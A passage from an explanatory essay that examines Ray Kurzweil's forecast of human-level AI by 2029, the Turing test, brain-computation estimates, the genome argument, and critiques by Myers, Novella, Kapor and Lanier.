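# When human-level AI will arrive, and whether reverse-engineering the brain yields its software

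## Human-level AI, the Turing test and three ways of using the brain

Human-level AI is a machine that can do all the intellectual tasks that people can. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges converse by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* recounts that Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with researchers working out the principles by which it operates and rebuilding them in a program.

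### What "human-level" means

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a machine that clearly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. This definition and the one for human-level AI both leave open which people set the standard and which tasks count, so forecasters choose differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) requires human-level AI to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Expert surveys often define it by occupation instead. In the version given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine must do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A profession involves long projects and work with colleagues and customers, so a machine could plausibly meet the DeepMind definition years before it met the survey one.

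Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adopts his definition. Genewein and colleagues require a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, more radically, that "human-level" is only a sociological comparison and not a formal property of a machine. People differ by education, culture and available tools, and even a representative person is good mainly at the tasks people have adapted to. This seems right as a point about theory. Forecasts can still be meaningful, but a forecaster has to specify which people and which tasks they mean.

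The choice of tasks matters a great deal, because machines do not progress evenly across human abilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on counting things in pictures. The model had three tries at each question and needed only one right answer. It solved 27.5% of the questions, all of which three people had independently answered correctly. Su and colleagues had removed the questions that models already found easy, so the result shows that there are pictures in which an ordinary adult can count and GPT-6 Astra cannot, but it is little evidence of how often the model miscounts in general. The model is far above almost everyone at research mathematics and below almost everyone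 on those pictures, so whether it is human-level depends on the test.

Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment with 758 consultants that the name comes from. Consultants who used a language model did much better work on tasks within its abilities, but did worse than those without it on a task that was about as hard but beyond the model.

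Scoring rules can also affect how models compare with people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy and tested 18 models on them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, while individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. When a question counted as solved only if the model was right on all four tries at each of four close variants, the average of the top five fell to 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues did not test people under this stricter rule, so how they would compare is unknown.

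### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing sought to avoid arguments over definitions by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a parlour game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out from their answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Everyone types so that their voices don't reveal who they are.

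Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. The standard is therefore the interrogator's error rate in the original game, and the machine does not have to fool everybody. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place, so the machine and the person both present themselves as human. The usual modern Turing test has this setup.

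Turing favours typed conversation because it draws a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities and lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but he notes that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. Because the game measures resemblance to a person, a machine must hide what it does too well, and it could fail through superhuman ability as well as through incompetence.

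Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose the imitation game because it does it so differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. On this view, only success in the game is informative about whether a machine thinks.

Turing left much of the procedure open, including the skill of the interrogator. The forecast in his paper assumes an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets two hours for each interview in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, a much harder version of the test.

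### Neurons, synapses and learning

The brain processes information largely through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A pulse travels along the neuron's output fibre, its axon, to junctions, called synapses, with other neurons. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own pulse. The strength of this effect varies between synapses. Roughly speaking, a neuron adds up the effects of the signals it receives within a short time and fires if the total passes a threshold.

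Textbooks put the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the figure to a study of four men's brains, which supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other count Goriely found, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places about 16 billion of the conventional 86 billion in the cortex, the folded outer sheet on which perception, language and planning depend, and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement. It puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or roughly one thousand to twelve thousand per neuron. A typical neuron fires only 0.5 to 4 times a second, and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts.

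How such a network learns is less certain than what it is made of. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. For example, the smell of coffee might reliably fire a certain neuron, while the sound of a grinder reaches the same neuron through synapses too weak to fire it. If the smell and sound kept arriving together, the weak synapses would strengthen until the sound alone could fire the neuron. Experimenters later found lasting changes of this kind in the hippocampus, a structure that is important for memory. When they stimulated certain fibres leading into it with rapid bursts, the synapses there stayed stronger afterwards. According to *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity*, a major mechanism is the movement of receptor molecules into and out of the receiving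 cell's membrane, where more receptors produce a bigger response to the same signal.

The larger claim, that a memory simply is a pattern of synaptic strengths, is still a hypothesis. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* treats it as one and lists supporting evidence, including synapses that changed in sea slugs after learning and synapses that strengthened in mice that had learned to fear a stimulus.

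### Computing power and trained networks

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, while total FLOP measures how much computation a task took.

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. This became known as Moore's law, a name people now use loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, for six decades, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, the amount a dollar buys doubles every 20 or 21 months and grows nearly 58-fold in ten years. The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown faster, about fourfold a year over the last decade, because developers have also spent more.

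An artificial neural network is a program loosely modeled on this biology. Each unit multiplies each input number by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*. A unit with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on computes *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where the weights *w* correspond to synaptic strengths and *b* shifts the threshold. Large networks stack many layers of these units.

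Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes an error. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly, a procedure called backpropagation. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

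new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

After many repetitions of this step, the network can perform the task, although no programmer wrote down how to do it. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next. This training resembles human learning only loosely. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² weights and similar parameters, and their training text at about 10¹³ words or word fragments. A person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, at least ten thousand times fewer. Backpropagation also differs from Hebb's rule, under which a synapse changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins, with no error computed at the network's output.

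### Extracting, copying and measuring

People who say the brain will help to build human-level AI may mean any of three things, which the debate often confuses. The first is reverse-engineering, which means extracting the brain's principles and is what Kurzweil had in mind. The second is whole brain emulation, which means copying the brain's structure, neuron by neuron, into a computer model that behaves as the original does. The third is only to measure the brain, to estimate how much computing a machine of similar ability would need.

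Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that gives the right outputs because it reproduces the internal causes of the original, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on one person's diary, which might write convincingly in that person's style but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. Training on what people have written is therefore a separate route to software from emulation, and it requires neither a theory of the brain nor a scan of one.

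The visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, shows how much the demands differ. An engineer who wants to use its principles has to know what it computes. Many of its neurons, for instance, respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the view. Knowing that, the engineer can write a short edge-detecting routine and run it over every patch of an image without knowing how any single cell connects to its neighbours. If nobody knows what a group of cells computes, a complete list of their connections is not enough by itself to write the routine.

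Somebody who wants to copy the region needs that list. Researchers have imaged and reconstructed one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A working copy would also need the strength of each synapse, the type of each cell and the rules by which the strengths change. Nearly all such maps come from electron microscopes, which show shapes and connections well but reveal little about the molecules that determine synaptic strength. The copyist can manage without a theory of vision but needs a theory of neurons to decide which biological details the model can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues consider which details matter a central unresolved question.

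Estimating the computation in the same cubic millimetre takes only a count of its neurons or synapses and a conversion rate. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second for each mouse neuron, depending on how much of the cell's internal structure the model includes. For 120,000 neurons, that is 36 billion to 480 billion FLOP per second. A cruder method counts one FLOP for each signal that arrives at a synapse. With 523 million synapses and about one signal a second at each, the total is roughly half a billion FLOP per second, about 70 to 900 times lower.

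The gap comes from the conversion rate between brain activity and computer operations, which counting alone cannot settle. Brains do not perform arithmetic on decimal numbers, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that the exact timing of signals and the chemical surroundings of a neuron can affect what it does. The rate therefore depends on how much of that activity matters for intelligence. Even a perfect figure would give only the size of the computer, and the software, such as a program that recognises faces in images, would still have to come from somewhere else.

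## Kurzweil's case for 2029: faster computers and a reverse-engineered brain

In his 2002 essay on the bet, Kurzweil explained why he expected to win. He predicted that computers would match the brain's raw capacity before 2020, leaving researchers about ten years to finish working out how the brain uses that capacity. He thought a machine built on the same principles could then read until it knew what an educated adult knows, and would soon outdo people. He had argued for many of these steps at greater length in 2001.

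### Exponential growth through successive S-curves

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The line curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

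Moore's law covers only the last of the five computing technologies Kurzweil counts: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it neared its limits. Computing as a whole kept improving because engineers moved to a new technology when progress on the old one slowed. Kurzweil expected engineers to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 and move to three-dimensional circuits.

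Kurzweil generalises from this record in his law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies improve exponentially, even as one technical approach replaces another, because people use each generation of tools to design the next. Chip designers, for example, use software that runs on earlier chips.

Kurzweil also put the idea into a simple mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows faster when people have more computing power to work with:

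*V* = *aW*

rate of growth of *W* = *bV*

Together these give a rate of growth of *abW*. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, as savings do at compound interest. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers is itself growing exponentially, which makes the percentage growth rate rise over time. He calls this double exponential growth. His formula for the twentieth-century machines is 10ⁿ calculations per second for $1,000, where

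*n* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For the year 2000 this gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on the assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge. If each improvement took more knowledge than the last, so that computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, then by the same reasoning computing power would grow linearly over time. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. His chart of computers fits the assumption, but it is not evidence that understanding of the brain grows in the same way.

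Since 2005 computing has kept improving exponentially, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, whereas the formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. He now puts the doubling time at about 16 months, up from the one year he reported in 2001.

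### Matching the brain's capacity

To estimate the brain's capacity, Kurzweil multiplies three numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection

In powers of ten this is 10¹¹ × 10³ × (2 × 10²) = 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate assumes that nearly all the brain's computing happens in its connections. He justifies this by arguing that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive. If a good deal of computing also happens inside the cell, his total could be too low. But his figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection is generous. If each signal arriving at a synapse counts as one calculation, the firing rates and synapse numbers that Zanichelli and colleagues report give a total of 5 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, 5 to 400 times lower than Kurzweil's.

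His dates varied slightly. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to reach the brain's capacity by 2010 and personal computers to reach it around 2020, although the formula in the same essay gives 2023 for a $1,000 machine. In 2002 he wrote that computers would reach that capacity before 2020.

Kurzweil replied to doubts about the calculation that even a large error would shift the date by relatively few years. This is true if growth continues. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, computers would need ten more doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year and just over 13 years at one every 16 months. But that delay would still move the date from 2020 to 2030 or later, after the bet had ended.

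In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

### Getting the software from the brain

Kurzweil was confident about the software partly because brain scanning was improving. Researchers could already freeze a dead brain, cut it into thin slices and examine each one, but the method was too slow and coarse for his purposes. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Kurzweil expected that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant detail from close up. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he estimated that the speed, bandwidth and cost-effectiveness of human brain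 scanning were doubling every year.

Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that the technology of the day would take thousands of years to read the whole genome. The technology improved so quickly that the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

Researchers with a brain scan would still have to work out what each region computes. Kurzweil thought this was manageable because each region contains much repetition, so nobody would need to reproduce every connection. In his 2002 essay, he counted about two dozen regions that researchers had already modelled, including those in Lloyd Watts's model of hearing. In the exchange with Lanier, he called it conservative to expect detailed models of all several hundred regions within thirty years.

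These numbers make the forecast look achievable. If the brain has 300 regions, going from 24 to all of them takes fewer than four doublings. Doing that in the 27 years from 2002 to 2029 requires one doubling every seven or eight years, far slower than the growth of computing.

The difficulty is that some regions are harder to model than others. Researchers tend to begin with the ones they find easiest, and a model can reproduce some of what a region does while missing the rest. Chao and Aggarwal's notes on a talk by Kurzweil (*AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, 2006) describe one of his examples, a simulation of the cerebellum with over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. The human cerebellum has about seven million times as many neurons. A small simulation can still be a fair test of a circuit that repeats throughout the region, but it does not show that anyone understands what the whole region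 does.

Kurzweil expected programmers to build a hierarchy of self-organizing systems (programs, such as neural networks, that adjust themselves to data) rather than write down the brain's knowledge as rules. They would learn from the brain how to arrange the parts and how each part should learn. The machine would begin with little knowledge, and people would then educate it, largely by having it read. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s. They could then read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals, and later collect knowledge from the web by themselves.

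Under this plan, researchers take the design of a good learner from the brain, and the learner gets most of its knowledge from human writing. So nobody has to discover how the brain stores a particular fact, such as the capital of France.

### From human-level to superhuman

Kurzweil thinks a machine that reaches human level will necessarily go far beyond it, partly because machines can share what they learn. A person who learns French can pass it on only by teaching, and the pupil has to do most of the work again. Kurzweil's team, by contrast, trained a speech-recognition program for years on thousands of hours of recordings, and anybody could then download the trained program in seconds. Computers can also remember billions of facts exactly, while people struggle to remember a handful of phone numbers.

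The argument from sharing is strong no matter how the software was developed. A trained network is a list of numbers, so an exact copy has all the skills of the original.

Kurzweil points out that electronic circuits are about ten million times faster than the connections in the brain. But the brain has 100 trillion connections working at the same time, so a computer that only matched its total capacity would think at roughly human speed. To think a thousand times faster, it would need about a thousand times more hardware, and software that could use it. At one doubling a year, that increase in hardware would take ten years, so the speed advantage might come soon after human-level AI but not immediately. Some work would also remain slow, since a biologist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for cells to grow.

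In his 2024 book, Kurzweil notes, as Turing did, that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test. He concludes that by the time a machine can pass, it will exceed the best people in most fields. This is plausible because AI has progressed unevenly. If a machine counts as human-level only once it has acquired the last ordinary human skill, it may have been superhuman at many others for years.

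From there, Kurzweil expects progress to speed up. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would first make themselves even more intelligent. He calls the resulting period of extremely rapid change the Singularity.

### The genome argument

Kurzweil argues that the brain's design must be far simpler than its wiring, because a brain grows from a genome, which does not hold much information. If the design were as complicated as the wiring, 27 years would be a very short time to understand it.

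The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair has four possible values, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil usually says 800 million. Much of the sequence repeats, so it can be compressed, and in 2002 he estimated the brain's design at about 23 million bytes after compression. His other estimates are similar. In 2001 he gave 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design, about the size of Microsoft Word. Chao and Aggarwal's 2006 notes give 30 to 100 million bytes for the whole genome. A press report of a 2010 talk gave 50 million bytes for the genome and 25 million for the brain, which it converted into a million lines of code.

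Specifying which of the brain's 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. Doing this for all 100 trillion connections would take about 460 trillion bytes, some 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection individually, and the wiring must result from general rules, together with chance and experience.

The press report provoked PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, to write *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which argues that the genome is only the data and that the program is the organism's development. The genome contains instructions for making proteins and for switching their production on and off. The brain takes shape through interactions among billions of cells, each of which responds to its neighbours, its surroundings and its own history. Deriving a brain from the genome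 would require simulating all of this.

Myers illustrates the problem with RHEB, a protein made of a chain of 184 units. He says it would come to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting. Biologists could not have worked out what RHEB does from its sequence alone. They had to alter proteins in experiments and measure the effects on others, and they learned that RHEB helps control how cells multiply as part of a complex system of interacting proteins.

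Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He had used the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. The information in the genome, he wrote, limits how much information the brain can contain before the brain interacts with its environment. He added that the brain is repetitive, with one module of four types of neuron occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex.

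This did not satisfy Myers (2010), who points out in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not tell anyone how complex the programs that run on it can be. The comparison is good up to a point, but those programs come from outside the processor, much as knowledge comes to a brain from outside. Kurzweil had already allowed for that in 2001, when he estimated that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

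The neurologist Steven Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, argues that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, vision with two eyes develops only if both eyes see, and the language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil's limit thus applies to a stage that never exists. Novella also objects that the modules are not simply repeated, because each has its own pattern of links to other regions and to the body.

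One way to judge the dispute is to list everything that could add information to a brain. Roughly:

information in an adult brain ≤ genome + the cell and its surroundings + experience + chance

The last two terms weaken Kurzweil's case less than his critics suggest. Myers observes that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is unique. If the differences are random, a programmer needs only a rule that produces varied neurons, not a record of each one. If they come from experience, the machine might acquire them by learning. Children who grow up in very different places all learn to see, so the visual experience a brain needs is probably not very specific, and pictures or video might be enough.

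A bigger problem is that the genome can be short partly because it relies on the cell's chemistry. A protein folds into its working shape under the laws of physics, so the genome needs no instructions for the folding. Programmers would have to simulate the chemistry of billions of cells, which would take far too much computing, or else discover simpler rules that give the same result, which neuroscientists are trying to do. So 25 million bytes of genome do not imply that 25 million bytes of software would be enough.

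Even a short program may be very hard to find. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but people took centuries to learn to play it well, and studying the rules more closely would not have helped them much.

The genome argument holds up only as a reply to pessimists who infer from the brain's trillions of connections that its software must have trillions of lines. The brain's wiring comes from a much smaller set of instructions. But the argument doesn't provide a method for finding the software or a date for finding it. Myers complained that Kurzweil had never measured how much of the brain scientists understood, how much remained to be learned or how fast they were learning it. Without those measurements, "exponential" progress could reach its goal in 5 years or in 50. This seems to me the most damaging objection to 2029 as a date for reverse-engineering the brain, and Kurzweil's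 count of modelled regions only partly answers it.

Novella was more sympathetic overall. He expected researchers to succeed eventually and agreed that many technologies improve exponentially. But he thought the Human Genome Project was a convenient example for Kurzweil, since the last tenth of the sequence was no harder to read than the first. He expected the brain to be like speech recognition, where each gain in accuracy had been harder than the one before. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later developed this idea into their own critique.

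### How the case changed after 2002

Kurzweil considered the brain an important source of software, but never described it as the only possible one. In his 2001 essay he also considered training neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and learn from documents, but he called the brain's blueprint the "most compelling" option. He told Lanier that reverse-engineering was a critical source of knowledge for human-level AI, though not the only route to it. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that computers would run on biologically inspired models devised "largely by understanding how the brain works".

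*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book, puts the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That is half the earlier figure, so computers would need only one fewer doubling to reach it. According to Chao and Aggarwal, Kurzweil called the brain the ultimate source of templates for intelligence in his 2006 talk, but he also listed AI research, studies of human performance and language as converging sources.

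Kurzweil's dates for the two projects were slightly inconsistent. In the 2010 exchange, he said that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, or by 2030, a year after he expected human-level AI. Both dates may have been approximate, or he may have thought a partial understanding would be enough.

Kurzweil had told Lanier that the brain consists of hundreds of regions, each organised differently. But in an interview reported in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he argued that the whole neocortex, the part of the cortex he associates with higher thought, runs a single algorithm. He based this on the pattern-recognizer theory in his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*. If he was right, researchers had one main algorithm to find instead of several hundred. He still gave 2029 as the date, now for a "functioning artificial brain".

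The change in *The Singularity is Nearer* is larger. Kurzweil divides the history of AI into a symbolic approach, in which experts write rules, and a connectionist one, in which networks learn from data. He considers connectionism's ability to solve problems "without understanding them" a major advantage. He recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him in 1964 that adding more layers would overcome its limitations. The idea became practical on a large scale only in the mid-2010s, when computing and training examples became cheap enough. Kurzweil estimates that the computing power a dollar bought grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

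In this account, hardware and data produced the breakthroughs. The early networks took some inspiration from the brain, but Kurzweil notes that researchers devised the method before they understood in detail how biological networks are organised. He still describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, and he uses neuroscience to explain why connectionism won. That is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2002, because it means that engineers arrived at something that resembles the brain in certain ways, not that they got their software by studying it. When asked in an interview transcribed by Coconote whether language models had taught people anything about their own brains, he mentioned the number of connections and added that the brain is organised rather differently.

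So reverse-engineering the brain is no longer central to Kurzweil's case for 2029. The parts that have lasted are the growth of computing and the plan to educate a self-organizing system by having it read. Language models come very close to that plan, although their developers built them without a theory of the brain.

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 forecast. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" and doubting that anyone would be convinced as early as 2026. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still stood by it. Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* quoted him as saying that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done". He presented this as people expanding who they are and did not mention reverse-engineering the brain.

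Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has become more ambitious. The bet requires a machine to pass for human in long typed conversations. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". A JD Supra discussion of the 2024 book interprets his standard as the level of the top experts in every field. A machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 and still fall well short of that level.

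Kurzweil makes a separate prediction for 2045. By then, according to his 2024 book, people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He calls this merger the Singularity and treats human-level AI as only a step towards it. He expects superhuman AI to help engineers connect the brain to computers during the 2030s, so that people can extend the neocortex with artificial neurons in the cloud.

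Kurzweil's 2045 prediction depends on his 2029 prediction, because he counts on advanced AI to do much of the engineering. But the first could be right and the second badly wrong, because a network can learn to hold a conversation without anyone knowing how the neocortex works. To add artificial neurons to a living neocortex, engineers would have to know which signals to send it and where.

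## The case that understanding the brain is too hard: Kapor, Allen and Greaves

Mitchell Kapor bet against Kurzweil because he doubted that a machine could get from books what people learn by living. Jaron Lanier had already argued that faster computers would not help much, because nobody had shown any ability to write the software. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that programmers would first need a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding would come slowly.

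### Bodies and emotions

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, starts from the freedom the judges have. They can ask about art, personal history or relationships, and can ask for analogies between them. His argument is roughly:

1. Human experience depends on having a body, senses and emotions.
2. Computers have none of these, so they cannot have human experiences.
3. Without human experiences, a computer cannot talk about them well enough to fool a clever judge who is trying to expose it.
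4. So a computer is very unlikely to pass the test.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) replied that machines would have bodies too, some physical and some in virtual reality. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning. He thought perceiving and responding to emotion was the most complex thing people do, so he expected this ability to be the main target of reverse-engineering. He also distinguished being conscious from behaving as a self-aware person does, and pointed out that the Turing test measures only behaviour.

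The weakest step in Kapor's argument is the claim that nobody can talk convincingly about an experience they have not had. People blind from birth can talk sensibly about colour because they have learned from others how sighted people use the words. A machine would have to do the same for every human experience. That is much harder, but the difficulty is in how much a machine can learn from other people's words, which is the subject of Kapor's next argument.

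### What books leave out

Kurzweil planned to educate his machine largely by having it read. Kapor objected:

1. People learn mainly from experience, and book learning is a layer on top.
2. Most of what they learn from experience is tacit, meaning that they know it but cannot put it into words.
3. Knowledge that nobody has put into words is not in books.
4. So a machine that has read every book will still lack most human knowledge, and a judge will notice.

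Kapor could imagine a machine winning the quiz show Jeopardy or getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. But he expected a machine educated by scanning a library to be at best an "idiot savant".

Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He accepted that most experience is not book learning, but replied that machines with bodies could learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact on the web. He added that a machine has no human past, so it would have to invent one and defend it under questioning, which is harder than describing a real one. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass the Turing test.

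Developers of language models mostly kept to the original plan and trained them on text. The results suggest that Kapor was wrong to infer that tacit knowledge is absent from books. Most English speakers could not explain why "big red ball" sounds right and "red big ball" sounds wrong, but almost every English book follows the rule, so a network that learns to predict the next word will learn it. Novelists show how embarrassed people behave without stating a theory of embarrassment. Developers also ask people to choose between a model's answers and train the model on their choices, and someone can pick the kinder of two replies without being able to define kindness.

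Kapor's argument is stronger for experiences that people rarely write about. Suppose a judge asks each contestant to say "button" with a pencil between their teeth and describe how the sound changes. A person can try it, while a language model has to work out the answer from what people have written about mouths, sounds and pencils. The model may succeed, but a judge who keeps inventing such questions is testing the sort of knowledge Kapor had in mind.

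GPT-6 Astra is strong at research mathematics but weak at counting things in pictures, which also fits Kapor's prediction to some extent. This evidence is indirect, because the judges in his bet can send only text, but it suggests that a machine can learn a great deal from what people write and still be poor at something they do without thinking.

### The brain as a computer

Kapor also objected to the theory behind Kurzweil's plan. Kurzweil assumed that human mental activity consists of algorithms running on networks of neurons, so a machine running the same algorithms would have the same abilities. Kapor called this "an assumption, not a result". His example was the endocrine system, which controls the hormones that regulate emotion. Emotion strongly affects thought, but Kapor wrote that scientists knew almost nothing about how closely this system and the brain interact.

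He added that scientists tend to explain the body by comparing it to the technology of their time. They had described the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard, and he expected them to abandon the comparison with computers as well.

Kurzweil replied that the endocrine system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. He agreed that the brain is not strictly digital, but said that digital machines can imitate analogue processes. Engineers could also build analogue circuits, as Carver Mead of Caltech had shown. He expected machines that would work in parallel and organise themselves, as the brain does, and would not much resemble the computers of 2002.

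His point about hormones is only partly convincing. A signal that carries little information takes little computation to simulate, but its effects may still be hard to understand, just as a single switch can change what a whole factory does. Kapor's historical examples are not entirely convincing either, since the heart is in fact a pump.

Kapor was right that Kurzweil had made an assumption, but it matters only if a machine has to think the way a brain does. Judges in a Turing test see typed answers, and a program might produce good ones by a very different process. Kapor's objection therefore counts more against Kurzweil's method than against his predicted date.

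Kapor also cited AI's history of disappointment as a reason for doubt. In the 1980s, investors funded expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The programs worked only in narrow fields, and many of the companies that built them failed. Kurzweil agreed that expert systems had disappointed but thought they were the wrong technique. He argued that human intelligence depends mainly on recognising patterns rather than following logical rules. He has been largely right about this, since the most capable systems now learn from data.

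### Whether software improves as hardware does

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, accepted that hardware was improving quickly. He objected that somebody would first have to write the software that let computers start designing better computers, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could. He thought his opponents avoided the problem by imagining that fast computers would somehow become smart and write the software themselves.

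Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, until they use up the improvement. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, because speech recognition and translation had got better. He claimed, more cautiously, that the basic techniques of programming had not kept up with hardware. One reason he gave was lock-in, meaning that an early design, even a poor one, becomes very hard to replace once many people and programs depend on it.

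Lanier thought the crucial question was whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of the nature of software itself. Either way, he did not think Moore's law would improve computers fast enough to overcome the problem without unforeseen ideas.

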